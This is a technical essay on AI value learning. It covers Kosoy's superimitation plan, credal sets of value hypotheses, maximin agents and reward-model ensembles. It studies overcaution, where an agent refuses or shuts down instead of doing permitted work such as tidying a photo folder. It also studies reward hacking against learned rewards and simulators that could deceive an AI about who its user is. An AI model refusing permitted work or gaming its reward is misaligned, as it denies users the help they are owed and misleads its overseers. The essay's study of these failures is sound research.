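People don't seem to have values like these, since they can imagine worlds that would be worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible explanation was that people aren't perfect physicalists, because our ancestors had no need to be. They also suggested that the mathematics might be wrong, that an agent can never be certain death is the end, or that we should accept the odd values. The principle also caused a problem for Kosoy's plan for learning values, because an AI that obeyed it would ignore a user's wish that certain computations not run. Kosoy thought this might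 not matter much, since the AI would have little incentive to run them.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents Kosoy's solution. Under the new test, a program counts as running only if the hypothesis implies that it must be. The agent can then act on the middle column of the table, so it has a reason to prevent the miserable life.

Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021, but called it "cheap" and expected it to interfere with learning. Under the new test, making a hypothesis more specific can add possibilities, when it should only rule them out. An agent that knows nothing about how computations relate to physics confidently concludes that they are unrelated. If it then adopts a more specific hypothesis, it may have to consider that a program is running after all. Nobody knows yet how much this affects learning, because there is still no learning theory for physicalist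 agents. Kosoy thinks the old principle reflected a real limit on agents, which can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't.

### Computational Superimitation

Kosoy's plan for learning values was originally called PreDCA, for "Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance". Kosoy later renamed it Physicalist Superimitation and then Computational Superimitation. To superimitate someone is to pursue the same goals as they do, but much more effectively. The AI does the first three steps for each hypothesis in its prior:

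1. Find the agents, which are the running programs that score highly on a measure of how well they pursue some goal.
2. Pick out the user from among them.
3. Infer the user's utility function.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility across all the hypotheses, using the utility function of each hypothesis's own user.

This specifies what the AI should maximise, not how to compute it. Kosoy hopes that a practical algorithm could approximate it.

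For the second step, Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with one person, the user, who sees everything it outputs while it watches them through a camera. The AI and the user affect each other more quickly and directly than the AI and anyone else do. The AI discards any hypothesis in which no agent, or more than one, has such a close connection with it. It infers values only from the user as they were before it could influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what they want. Because the hypothesis describes the user as a program, it also specifies what they would do in situations that never arise.

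The AI might also consider hypotheses in which it is inside a simulation run by someone who wants to control it. In the discussion of *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (Soto, 2022), Kosoy argued that if the simulators made themselves look like the user, the AI would find two users and so discard the hypothesis. Soto replied that the simulators could also weaken the real user's connection with the AI until that person no longer qualified as the user.

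Kosoy's later answer relies on a conjecture that physicalist agents converge on similar beliefs if they are in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. To deceive the AI about its user, the simulators would have to simulate the user too. A user who reasoned like a physicalist would then find the simulation about as plausible as the AI did. This would help because Kosoy counts an AI as aligned if it maximises the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs. But the conjecture is unproved, and the simulators might need only a rough copy of the user, which might not count as an agent.

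The fourth step has a different problem, because the AI has to average utility functions that may not share a scale. For example, the user may want to free up space under one hypothesis and keep everything under another. An early outline of the plan had the AI normalise the functions but didn't specify how. In an optional extra step, the possible users bargain with each other, starting from the policy that maximises the average.

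### Inferring the utility function

Let K(U) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a utility function U. In the 2022 version of the plan, the probability that U is the user's utility function is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well under U as the user's policy).

A function therefore gets a high weight if it is simple and the user satisfies it much better than chance. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the user's policy takes 100 bits to describe, though a real person's would take vastly more.

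| Candidate utility function | Bits to describe | Chance of doing as well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple goal that the user pursues well | 20 | 2^−90 | 2^70 |
| Do exactly what the user does | 100 | 2^−100 | 1 |
| The opposite of the simple goal | 21 | about 1 | 2^−21 |
| Nothing matters | 2 | 1 | 2^−2 |

The result depends on how the random policies are chosen. One commenter considered the case where every sequence of actions is equally likely. If the user makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices, a random policy matches them all with probability 2^−1000, so "do exactly what the user does" gets a weight of 2^900 and could easily outweigh any realistic goal. Kosoy and Appel suggest a prior that favours simple policies. The user's policy then has a probability of about 2^−100, however many choices it covers, which gives the weight of 1 in the table.

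The preference for simple functions may itself be a problem. Kosoy told Will Petillo in a 2023 interview that human values are complicated and specific, and that love, friendship and our sense of beauty exist because of accidents of evolution. Under the formula, a detail that adds 10 bits to the description is worth including only if it makes the user's success at least 1,024 times harder to match by chance. The AI could therefore leave out something that matters a lot to the user but affects few of their choices. This is less likely if the AI can learn from more than outward behaviour. Kosoy speculates that a more developed version of the theory would also treat some of a person's inner mental life as part of their policy.

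The AI could infer a user's utility function exactly only if the user were ideal, and nobody could improve on what an ideal user does. With a real user, mistakes in the inferred function might cancel out the benefits of pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy proposes giving the AI some other advantage over the user, preferably more computing power. The AI could then do better than even a user whose behaviour made their goals perfectly clear.

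Kosoy has suggested that if several utility functions fit an imperfect user about equally well, the AI could choose between them arbitrarily, or perhaps use a risk-averse method. The risk-averse method is the closest the plan comes to a credal set of utility functions. If that method takes the worst case across the functions, they will again need a common scale.

### Do people have utility functions?

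Kosoy defends the idea that people have utility functions. A common objection is that behavioural economists have found that people often choose inconsistently, but Kosoy suspects that many of these findings wouldn't replicate. Kosoy also argues that when people learn about an irrational habit, they recognise it as irrational and usually change it if the stakes are high enough. This suggests that the habit comes from limited information, limited computation or noise, and isn't part of what they want.

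Ellsberg's subjects are an awkward case for this argument because they stood by their choices after seeing the contradiction. However, their choices conflict with a single prior, not with a utility function.

The harder problem is separating people's values from their beliefs. Someone who takes an umbrella might think there is a 20% chance of rain and mildly dislike getting wet, or think there is a 10% chance and dislike it twice as much. Kosoy notes that different combinations of a prior and a utility function can lead to the same decisions, so an AI that knows neither can at best recover their product. The simplest version of the inference avoids this problem by assuming the AI knows the user's prior.

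Kosoy's second argument is that anyone who asks whether an AI is good or safe already assumes that people have values. The assumption can be useful without being exactly true. Astronomers talk about the sun's centre of mass, although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. Some people object that a person is more like several agents with different goals, or that people's preferences change over time. Kosoy replies that the theory may need extensions to cover these cases, but that several agents might cooperate so well that they act as one. Kosoy would develop the simple model first and replace it only if it proved inadequate.

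This is a reasonable way to do research, but the second argument doesn't show that people have complete utility functions. Someone with the kind of incomplete ranking Eckersley proposes can still judge that one AI is better than another, even if they can't rank some other pairs. For such a person, the plan's third step would have no single right answer.

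## How wide the set of possible values should be

If an agent plans for the worst case over several utility functions instead of inferring one, someone has to decide which functions to include. Too small a set can omit what the user cares about, but widening it too far can rule out almost everything worth doing.

### Two kinds of width

A set of possible values has a list of value hypotheses and a range of weightings over that list. A weight can be the probability that a hypothesis is right or, if the user's values are a mixture, its share of influence. The list is wide if it contains very different utility functions, and the range is wide if the weight on some hypothesis or group of hypotheses can vary a lot.

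In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) measure imprecision by the largest gap between a belief's upper and lower evaluations of the same thing. If there are two hypotheses, v1 and v2, and the weight on v2 can be anything from 0 to c, the largest gap between upper and lower probabilities is c. The gap is 0 if only one weighting is allowed and 1 if every weighting is allowed.

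The assistant with the photographs shows what the cap does. Deleting the near-duplicates (A) is worth 12 under v1 and −1 under v2, moving them into a compressed archive (C) is worth 9 and 2, and sorting everything (B) is worth 3 under both. If v2 has weight w, the expected values are

A: 12(1 − w) − w = 12 − 13w
C: 9(1 − w) + 2w = 9 − 7w
B: 3.

Shutdown is worth 0. No option's value rises with w, so each option's minimum over the range from 0 to c is at w = c. A and C have the same minimum when 12 − 13c = 9 − 7c, so c = 0.5. C and B have the same minimum when 9 − 7c = 3, so c = 6/7, or about 0.86.

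| Cap on v2's weight | A | C | B | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 3 | A |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3 | A or C |
| 0.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3 | C |
| 6/7 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 | C or B |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | B |

These thresholds depend on the scale of v2. If we multiply v2 by 4, C becomes the best single option for every cap above 0.2, and B is never best. A cap of 0.7 therefore means little until the designer has chosen a normalisation.

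### Confidence regions

One way to set the width is to collect people's comparisons of pairs of results and keep every reward function that fits them well enough. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that people's choices follow the logistic formula with a known noise level. If the comparisons cover every feature, the region contains each vector of feature weights θ that satisfies

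‖θ − θ̂‖ ≤ K √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where θ̂ is the best-fitting vector, n is the number of comparisons, K is a constant and δ is the allowed probability that the region misses the truth. The distance gives more weight to errors in directions that the comparisons tested. The radius shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

With ten features, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% enlarges the radius by only about 14%. The constant γ has a much larger effect. It equals 1/(2 + e^m + e^−m), where m is the largest size the designer assumes any reward can have, and raising m from 1 to 5 makes the radius about 30 times as large. A larger m allows for stronger preferences, and people with very strong preferences nearly always give the same answer, which reveals little about how strong those preferences are.

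Zhu and colleagues also show why a single best estimate isn't enough. In one problem with four actions, an agent that trusts the estimate loses at least 0.1 on average however many comparisons it has, while the loss of an agent that plans for the worst case over the region shrinks like 1/√n. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that an action that appears only a few times in the data can look excellent by luck, and an agent that picks the highest estimate will then choose it. If the bounds are valid, an agent that instead picks the action with the highest lower bound loses at most the gap between the best action's true value and its lower bound. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies this rule to choosing among a language model's candidate responses.

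*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) shows that among regions equally likely to contain the truth, a smaller one gives a better bound on the loss. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a region that holds at every stage of data collection simultaneously, which requires an extra logarithmic factor.

The theory usually leaves constants such as K unspecified, so developers have to tune them. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) tests multipliers of 1, 5 and 10, and chooses 5 because 1 gives little protection and 10 makes the agent too conservative. This test measures how far each choice falls short of the best one, which requires knowing the true reward. Outside a simulation, a designer who is unsure what people value doesn't know the true reward.

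### Starting from a best guess

If there is too little data for a confidence region, a designer can start with a best guess and allow some departure from it. Contamination replaces a fraction ε of the best guess ŵ with any weighting q of the hypotheses on the list:

w = (1 − ε)ŵ + εq.

An option's lower expectation is then (1 − ε) times its value under the best guess, plus ε times its worst value under any hypothesis on the list. This suits a designer who gives the best guess a weight of 1 − ε and doesn't know how to distribute the remaining ε among the hypotheses.

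A divergence ball instead contains every weighting whose distance from the best guess is at most r, where the distance could be

Σ w_i log(w_i/ŵ_i).

It assumes that weightings close to the best guess in this sense are the plausible ones. If the best guess gives v2 a weight of 0.3, the same two changes of choice occur at these settings:

| Change of choice | Cap | Contamination ε | Divergence r |
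|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.087 |
| C to B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The two methods can be made to agree about v2, but they treat unlikely hypotheses differently. Suppose the best guess gives some hypothesis a weight of 0.1%. At the settings in the first row, contamination lets that weight rise to about 29%, while the ball lets it rise only to about 3%. If the best guess gives a hypothesis no weight, no distribution in the ball gives it any, because the divergence would be infinite.

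This matters for the professional photographer, who needs every original at full quality. Suppose we add the photographer's values, v3, to the list but give them no weight in the best guess. Under v3, compression is worth −20, deletion −40 and sorting 3. With contamination, the agent then switches from A to C at ε = 0.06 (down from 0.29) and from C to B at ε = 0.14 (down from 0.80). With the ball, adding v3 changes nothing.

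Balls can also contain reward functions. To prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people want, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) considers the worst reward function within a fixed distance of the estimate. It measures distance using the features of ordinary responses, so that distance is a poor guide to how wrong the estimate could be about something that never varies across ordinary responses.

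### Asking people and listing moral views

A designer could list the moral views that informed people defend and allow any weighting of them. This avoids choosing weights, but somebody still has to decide which views are defensible. A single extreme view can then determine the minimum for most options. In the example, allowing any weighting of v1 and v2 sets the cap to 1, so the agent always picks B.

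People can also state ranges directly, as climate scientists do. Brian Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, cites their best estimate of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, which is 3°C. The scientists have high confidence that the figure is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. A city could similarly ask residents how many minutes of waiting are as bad as one accident, and how sure they are. This assumes that people can answer such questions, and that "fairly sure" means about the same to each of them. Climate scientists can also check their ranges against later measurements, which may not be possible for ranges about how bad an accident is.

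People may find it easier to compare options than to assign numbers to them. *Confidence in preferences* (Hill, 2012) describes someone who is confident that sacrificing one life to save a hundred is right, less confident when it would save only five, and unsure whether to sacrifice a gifted musician for a talented economist. The designer could keep every ranking that agrees with the confident judgements. But these rankings contain no numbers, so a maximin agent would still need a utility function for each.

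### When the truth is outside every candidate

A confidence region contains the true feature weights with probability 1 − δ only if such weights exist. If the features are the space freed and the number of pictures kept, but the user cares about image quality, no weighting of the features describes the user. The region still shrinks like 1/√n, but around the wrong reward function that best fits the data.

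Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove that even a learner that is free to go beyond its candidates can't always avoid this problem. Their result concerns a learner that chooses actions in many different contexts, using a fixed set of data. In the worst case, its expected regret per decision is at least

(1/48) × (√(Ms) + R √(M log₂F / N)),

where s is the average squared error of the best candidate, F is the number of candidates, N is the number of observations, R is the largest possible reward and M measures how poorly the data cover the relevant actions. More observations shrink the second term but not the first.

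In their construction, every candidate assigns two actions the same value in certain contexts, although one is better. There are so many of these contexts that the learner rarely sees any one often enough to learn which action is better. If rewards run from 0 to 1, each action appears in half the data and s is 0.01, their proof gives an expected regret of at least 0.025. The number of such contexts can grow with the amount of data, so the result doesn't rule out eventually learning the truth in a fixed problem.

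*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers two worlds whose rewards differ only in situations where people's feedback is misleading. A learner with a limited number of questions can't tell the worlds apart unless it can direct its questions to those situations. A designer who knew where the feedback was misleading could arrange this, but designers often don't know.

A set of every possible utility function would be certain to include the one that describes human values. But it would also include the negative of each function, so no policy would have a better worst case than shutdown. A useful guarantee therefore requires some limit on what people might value.

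The set can still give a guarantee if it doesn't contain the true function. If some weighting of the candidates gives every outcome a value within η of the true one, an option's true expected value is at least its lower expectation minus η. Compression is worth −20 to the photographer but at least 2 under any weighting of v1 and v2, so η would have to be at least 22, which would make the guarantee worthless.

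### What each mistake looks like

If the set leaves out something people value, the agent can do more damage to it than it would by acting at random. Suppose the assistant can choose how strongly to compress the photographs, and all its hypotheses assign value to free space but none to image quality. The assistant will choose the strongest setting, because that setting scores highest under every hypothesis. A setting chosen at random would usually do less damage. Because the lower expectation is high and every hypothesis favors the same choice, the assistant's calculation gives it no reason to ask the user first.

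Zhu and colleagues connect their result about best estimates to a pattern that Gao and colleagues found in 2022. As training optimises a model against a learned reward, the true reward first rises and then falls. A developer who looked only at the learned reward would miss the fall.

A set that is too wide causes more visible problems, because the agent keeps rejecting actions that people would endorse. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an extreme example, using a class of reward functions that is simple by the paper's own measure. An agent that scores each response by its lowest reward under any function consistent with its data gives both available responses 0, so it can't identify the good one.

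In the photograph example, a wrong cap does limited harm. If the cap is 0 but v2 is right, the agent deletes pictures and gets −1 instead of 3, a loss of 4. If the cap is 1 but v1 is right, it sorts and gets 3 instead of 12, a loss of 9. If v3 is right but missing from the list, compression loses 23 and deletion loses 43, and we could make these losses as large as we liked by imagining a user who cares more. This is a reason to be less strict about which hypotheses to list than about how much weight to allow them, for example by including many and capping the unlikely ones tightly, though this doesn't help with a value that nobody thought to list.

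### Wider sets for higher stakes

So far, the agent has used the same set for every decision. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) proposes using a wider set when more is at stake. Suppose a regional governor is asked to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. Advisers disagree somewhat, but the governor accepts the estimate that the fumes have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the fields, and approves the factory. The next proposal is to grow genetically modified maize on the same site. The estimated probability that its pollen reaches the fields is the same, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger. The governor no longer feels sure enough of the estimate to rely on it.

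Hill turns this into a pair of bets on an urn with a million balls. The governor knows that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers think at most ten are.

| | Ball is blue | Ball is red | Worst case using advisers' limit | Worst case using known limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bet | +$10,000 | −$1 million | +$9,989.90 | −$100 |
| Large bet | +$10 million | −$1 billion | +$9,989,900 | −$100,000 |

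A governor who uses the advisers' limit for the small bet and the known limit for the large one accepts the small bet and refuses the large one. No fixed credal set allows this, because multiplying all the payoffs by a thousand also multiplies the bet's lower expectation by a thousand, which can't change its sign.

Hill represents the governor's beliefs by nested credal sets, each inside the next. A judgement that holds throughout a larger set is one the governor holds with more confidence. A function D, the "cautiousness coefficient", picks a set for each level of stakes, and the value of an option f is

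min over p in D(σ(f)) of E_p[u(f)],

where σ(f) measures the stakes by how bad the worst possible outcome of f is. This weakens Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence axiom. Raising the stakes can make an option less attractive relative to a guaranteed amount, but never more attractive.

Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, compares the nested sets to groups within a scientific community. The innermost set represents the leading scientists, the next represents all full professors, and so on up to the whole community. The more serious a decision is, the more of the community has to agree, from only the leading scientists for a trivial decision to everyone for a grave one. A fixed set wide enough for a billion-dollar bet would make someone needlessly cautious about a one-dollar bet.

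Hill's 2018 paper keeps the utility function precise, but *Confidence in preferences* applies the same nesting to preferences. The agent needs more confidence in its value judgements for more important choices, and defers if it doesn't have enough. For the photographs, a designer could use a cap of 0.4 for a folder of ten pictures and 0.7 for a lifetime's collection. The assistant would then delete near-duplicates from the folder but compress them in the collection, even if the collection's values were just the folder's values multiplied by a thousand.

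This creates two problems. First, the stakes have to be those of the whole policy, because an assistant that treated the collection as a thousand separate folders would delete near-duplicates from all of them. Second, measuring the stakes requires knowing how bad the outcomes are, which the agent is uncertain about. Deleting a picture is minor under v1 and a disaster under v3. If v3 isn't on the list, the agent will underestimate the stakes and use a narrow set when a wide one would be most useful.

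### A prior over widths

The closest infra-Bayesian counterpart is an ordinary prior over laws of different widths. Suppose the cap is 0.2 with probability 0.5, 0.6 with probability 0.3, and 1 with probability 0.2. The agent averages the three minima. Each minimum occurs at its cap, so the result is the same as for a single cap at the average, 0.48, and the agent picks A. Such a mixture is always equivalent to some credal set, so it can't reproduce the governor's choices.

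It lets the agent learn which width to use, but the excluded branch affects what the agent learns. Suppose the user makes a remark that has probability 0.1 under v1 and 0.7 under v2. The remark's probability is between 0.1 and 0.22 with a cap of 0.2, and between 0.1 and 0.7 with a cap of 1. If the branch without the remark would have had the worst possible value, the update multiplies each law's weight by the lowest probability that law allows for the remark. This is 0.1 for both laws, so their relative weights stay the same even though the remark favours v2. If the excluded branch would have had the best possible value, the update uses the highest probabilities, 0.22 and 0.7, and the wide law gains weight relative to the narrow one.

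Infradistributions that aren't credal sets can make the agent more cautious at higher stakes. For example, the governor could have one a-measure with the advisers' limit and a constant of 0, and another with the known limit and a constant worth $50,000. The large bet is worth −$100,000 + $50,000 = −$50,000 under the second, so the governor refuses it. The small bet is worth $49,900 under the second and $9,989.90 under the first, so the first determines the minimum and the governor accepts. The constant, which someone still has to choose, keeps the more pessimistic distribution from affecting the decision until enough money is at stake.

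### Is a width as arbitrary as a prior?

A critic could say that a designer who can't justify a weight of exactly 0.35 can't justify a cap of exactly 0.7 either. *Should you go with your best guess?* accepts that the boundaries of a set are somewhat arbitrary, but argues that beliefs are often vague, so any exact representation will involve some arbitrary choices, and that a set involves fewer than a single distribution does.

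This reply is weaker for maximin than for maximality, the essay's own rule. With a cap of 0.7, maximality permits both A and C and leaves the choice to other considerations. Maximin always picks one option, and in the photograph example it picks the same one with a cap of 0.7 as with a single weight of 0.7, so the number the designer chose still determines what the agent does.

A better defence of the cap is that it only has to be at least as high as the true weight on v2, and an upper bound is often easier to argue for than an exact value. If the true weight is anything up to 0.7, option C is worth at least 4.1. A designer who instead settles on a single weight of 0.35 will choose A, which is worth only 2.9 if the true weight is 0.7.

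Another suggestion is to weight the members of the set. *Representing credal imprecision* (Lassiter 2019) defends hierarchical Bayesian models, which use a prior over priors, as an alternative to sets. Such a model can represent how unsure someone is about a probability. But if the agent then maximises expected utility, only the average affects its choice, so a uniform prior over weights from 0 to 0.7 leads to the same choice as a single weight of 0.35. *Should you go with your best guess?* adds that people often can't settle on these higher-level weights either, and that being able to name a number when forced to doesn't make it a belief.

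Giving every possibility equal weight doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on how we describe the possibilities. In the traffic example, an accident was as bad as somewhere between 100 and 1,000 minutes of waiting. If every number of minutes in that range is equally likely, the average is 550. If we instead measure a minute of waiting as a fraction of an accident, and every fraction from 0.001 to 0.01 is equally likely, the average is 0.0055, which makes an accident as bad as about 182 minutes. A set that contains the whole range is the same under both descriptions, but it removes only part of the arbitrariness, because the maximin choice can still depend on whether the city measures harm in minutes or accidents.

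Hill's nested sets require less precision in one respect, since a designer only has to order them, without assigning them probabilities. But the designer also has to choose the function that matches sets to stakes. Hill treats this function as a matter of taste, like a person's utility function. That is reasonable for someone making their own decisions, but an AI system's designers would be choosing how cautious to be with other people's values.

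## Overcaution and what reduces it

A single value hypothesis can make a maximin agent useless. Suppose we keep v1 and v2 from the photograph example but replace the photographer's values with a new v3, under which the user wants nobody to touch the folder.

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete | 12 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C: archive | 9 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| B: sort | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
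| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximin rule now picks shutdown. Lotteries don't help, because a plan that acts with probability q is worth −q under v3. Changing the scale doesn't help either, since multiplying v3 by 0.001 still leaves its ratings below zero. With only v1 and v2 on the list, B and C were better than shutdown on every scale, but that is no longer true once v3 is added.

Overcaution means refusing an action because some value hypothesis in the set condemns it, even though people would endorse it. A hypothesis that rates every action below shutdown is a blocking member of the set. Shutting down is overcautious if v1 is right, because the assistant gives up a gain of 12 to avoid a loss of 1, but not if v3 is right.

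If the set contains only v1 and its negative, −v1, the assistant also has no better option than shutdown. But if the designer caps the weight on −v1 at c, deletion is worth at least 12(1 − c) − 12c = 12 − 24c, so the assistant deletes pictures whenever c is below a half.

### How much weight an objection needs

Suppose the set allows contamination by a fraction ε, and an action gains g over shutdown under the best guess and loses L under the worst hypothesis. Its lower expectation is (1 − ε)g − εL, so the agent takes it over shutdown only if

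ε < g / (g + L).

For a gain of 1, a possible loss of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a loss of 99 gives 1%, and a loss of 999,999 gives one in a million.

An ordinary Bayesian who gave the bad hypothesis a probability of ε would stop at the same point. The two agents differ when different actions are bad under different hypotheses. Suppose there are 100 possible actions, and each gains 1 except under one hypothesis, different for each action, where it loses 99. A Bayesian who spreads a probability of 2% evenly over these hypotheses gives each one 0.02%. Every action is then worth 0.98, and the Bayesian takes one of them. The agent that uses contamination puts the whole 2% on whichever hypothesis is worst for the action it is considering. Every action is then worth 0.98 − 1.98 = −1, so it shuts down. A longer list of hypotheses can therefore make this agent overcautious even if their total weight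 stays the same.

A blocking member can also make the agent less careful about everything else. When its best guess gave v2 a weight of 0.3, the assistant switched from deleting to archiving at ε = 0.29 and from archiving to sorting at ε = 0.80. Adding v3, the hypothesis that nobody should touch the folder, gives all three actions the same worst case, −1, so contamination no longer favours the gentler ones. The assistant then deletes pictures until ε reaches 8.1/9.1, or 0.89, and shuts down above that. For any ε between 0.29 and 0.89, it therefore deletes pictures that it would have archived or sorted without v3.

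### When doing nothing does harm

Regulators face a similar problem when they can't assign probabilities to the harms of a new technology. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) warns that eliminating the worst case can impose high costs, give up large benefits or create new risks that are just as uncertain. Delay can also do serious harm, as in the coronavirus pandemic. Ideally, an agency would compare the costs and benefits of waiting, but it usually lacks the information to do so, which is also why waiting is attractive.

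Giving shutdown a value of zero protects people from what the agent does, but it can hide the harm it does by not acting. In the photograph example, suppose the disk is nearly full, and if the assistant does nothing, the camera won't be able to save the rest of the user's holiday pictures. Under v1 and v2, this is a loss of 5. If shutdown keeps its value of 0, the loss can only appear as an extra 5 for every action under those two hypotheses. Because of v3, each action's lowest value is still −1, so the assistant still shuts down. But if we set the zero at "the folder stays as it is and the camera keeps working", shutdown has a lowest value of −5 and all three actions are better.

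Developers of language models make a similar choice. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its harmfulness below a limit. They then test the model on separate data. If they can't be confident that the model meets the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", an outcome they assume is safe. Developers may then go back to the base model, but the test doesn't check whether the base model is more harmful than the one that failed.

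Minimax regret counts a missed benefit as a loss, so it gives inaction no special status. In the table above, shutdown falls 12 short of the best option under v1, while archiving is never more than 3 short. Archiving therefore has the smallest maximum regret despite v3, though this result still depends on the units of the value functions.

Inaction is sometimes the best choice. Sunstein discusses three conditions under which the philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable: people can't assign reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives could have outcomes they could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, illustrates this with a choice between an option that leads to either $100 or being shot and one that leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, few people would risk being shot for an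 extra $50. The photographs example meets at most the first condition, since the user may care a lot about the free space and the loss under v3 is small. A choice in which an AI system risks disaster for a slightly better result could meet all three.

### Relaxing the minimum

Designers can make the agent less cautious in several ways. The table shows when the assistant still shuts down with v1, v2 and v3 on the list, and what it does otherwise.

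| Remedy | Shuts down if | Otherwise chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove v3 | Never | B |
| Cap v3's weight at c | c is above 0.75 | B |
| Prior over laws, with probability p that v3 is possible | p is above 0.75 | B |
| Soft minimum with parameter β | β is below 0.93 | B up to β = 1.46, then C |
| Weight α on the best case and 1 − α on the worst | α is below 0.08 | A |

Removing a hypothesis is the simplest remedy, and Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle allows this because the principle considers only realistic threats. There is a good case for removing v3, since the user asked the assistant to tidy the folder. But a general rule such as "drop the harshest member" would also have removed the professional photographer, whose objections were much stronger, and would leave the agent unprotected against the most serious mistakes. If the objection comes from an overseer, dropping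 it also means overruling a person, so designers would have to decide whether a single dissenter should have a veto.

A cap keeps the objection but limits its influence. Sorting is worth at least 3(1 − c) − c = 3 − 4c, which is positive for any cap below 0.75. If v3 rated every action −99 instead of −1, the cap would have to be below 0.029. The designer therefore needs the tightest cap for the most severe objection, and has to accept that the user will suffer the full loss if that objection is right.

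A prior over laws gives the same numbers. Under one law, only v1 and v2 are possible, and under the other, v3 is possible too. If the second law has probability p, sorting is worth 3(1 − p) − p. Unlike a fixed cap, p can change as the agent learns. But an assistant that starts with p above 0.75 shuts down and never sees how the user would have reacted, so it may stay shut down. The designer also has to supply a probability, which the approach was meant to avoid. The trap bandit's agent didn't need one, but it avoided the better arm in safe worlds.

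The soft minimum replaces the lowest value with a compromise between the lowest value and the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it from a game in which an adversary can move away from the designer's weighting p of the hypotheses but pays for doing so. The score of an option with value r is

min over Q of (E_Q[r] + β D(Q‖p)) = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)],

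where D is the same divergence that defined the balls around a best guess. When β is very large, moving away from p is too expensive and the score is the average. As β approaches 0, the adversary can move freely and the score approaches the lowest value.

The soft minimum is compatible with infra-Bayesianism because each Q corresponds to an a-measure with a total of 1 and a constant of βD(Q‖p), and these a-measures together form an infradistribution. The soft minimum also makes the agent more cautious when more is at stake, because multiplying every payoff by 1,000 affects the agent's choices in the same way as dividing β by 1,000.

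The drawbacks are that the designer has to choose p (equal weights in the table) and that β depends on the units of utility. One hypothesis that assigns very low values can also still block every action. With K equally weighted hypotheses, the soft minimum can't exceed the lowest value by more than β log K. So if one hypothesis out of ten assigns every action a value of −99, the agent shuts down unless β is at least 43. With β that large, the agent nearly ignores small disagreements between hypotheses.

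Mixing the best and worst cases, as the Hurwicz criterion does, works badly here. Deletion scores 12α − (1 − α) = 13α − 1, archiving scores 10α − 1 and sorting scores 4α − 1. When α passes 1/13, the assistant switches from shutting down to deleting pictures, and it never chooses archiving or sorting. All three actions have the same worst case, so the most favorable hypothesis determines which one it takes.

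### Asking first

Asking the user what they want seems the obvious way to reduce overcaution. Suppose asking lowers the value of the outcome by 0.1, the user answers truthfully, and the assistant then takes the best action. This plan is worth 11.9 under v1, 2.9 under v2 and −0.1 under v3.

The maximin agent still shuts down, since −0.1 is less than 0. As with the path that might lead to a snake, information can't raise a minimum that the agent can guarantee without it. A designer could forbid the assistant to shut down without asking. Following the answer would then have the same lowest value as asking and then doing nothing, but would be better under v1 and v2.

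Asking helps much more when the objection has limited weight. With a gain of 1 and a possible loss of 99, an agent using contamination would act only if ε was below 1%. If it can first ask whether the objection is right, at a loss of 0.1, its gain becomes 0.9 and its worst loss becomes 0.1, which raises the threshold to 90%.

This requires an honest answer from someone who understands the question and is available in time. In the original example, the user was on a long flight. An assistant that asked about every picture would also leave the user with most of the work.

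### Language models trained against several reward models

Some researchers have tested worst-case reasoning about rewards on language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then either train a language model to produce high-scoring responses or generate many responses and pick the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-n sampling. Both methods favour responses that the reward model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the resulting reward hacking as decision-making under model misspecification, which is also the problem that infra-Bayesianism addresses.

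Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They scored each response by the five models' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. In one version of the experiment, they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

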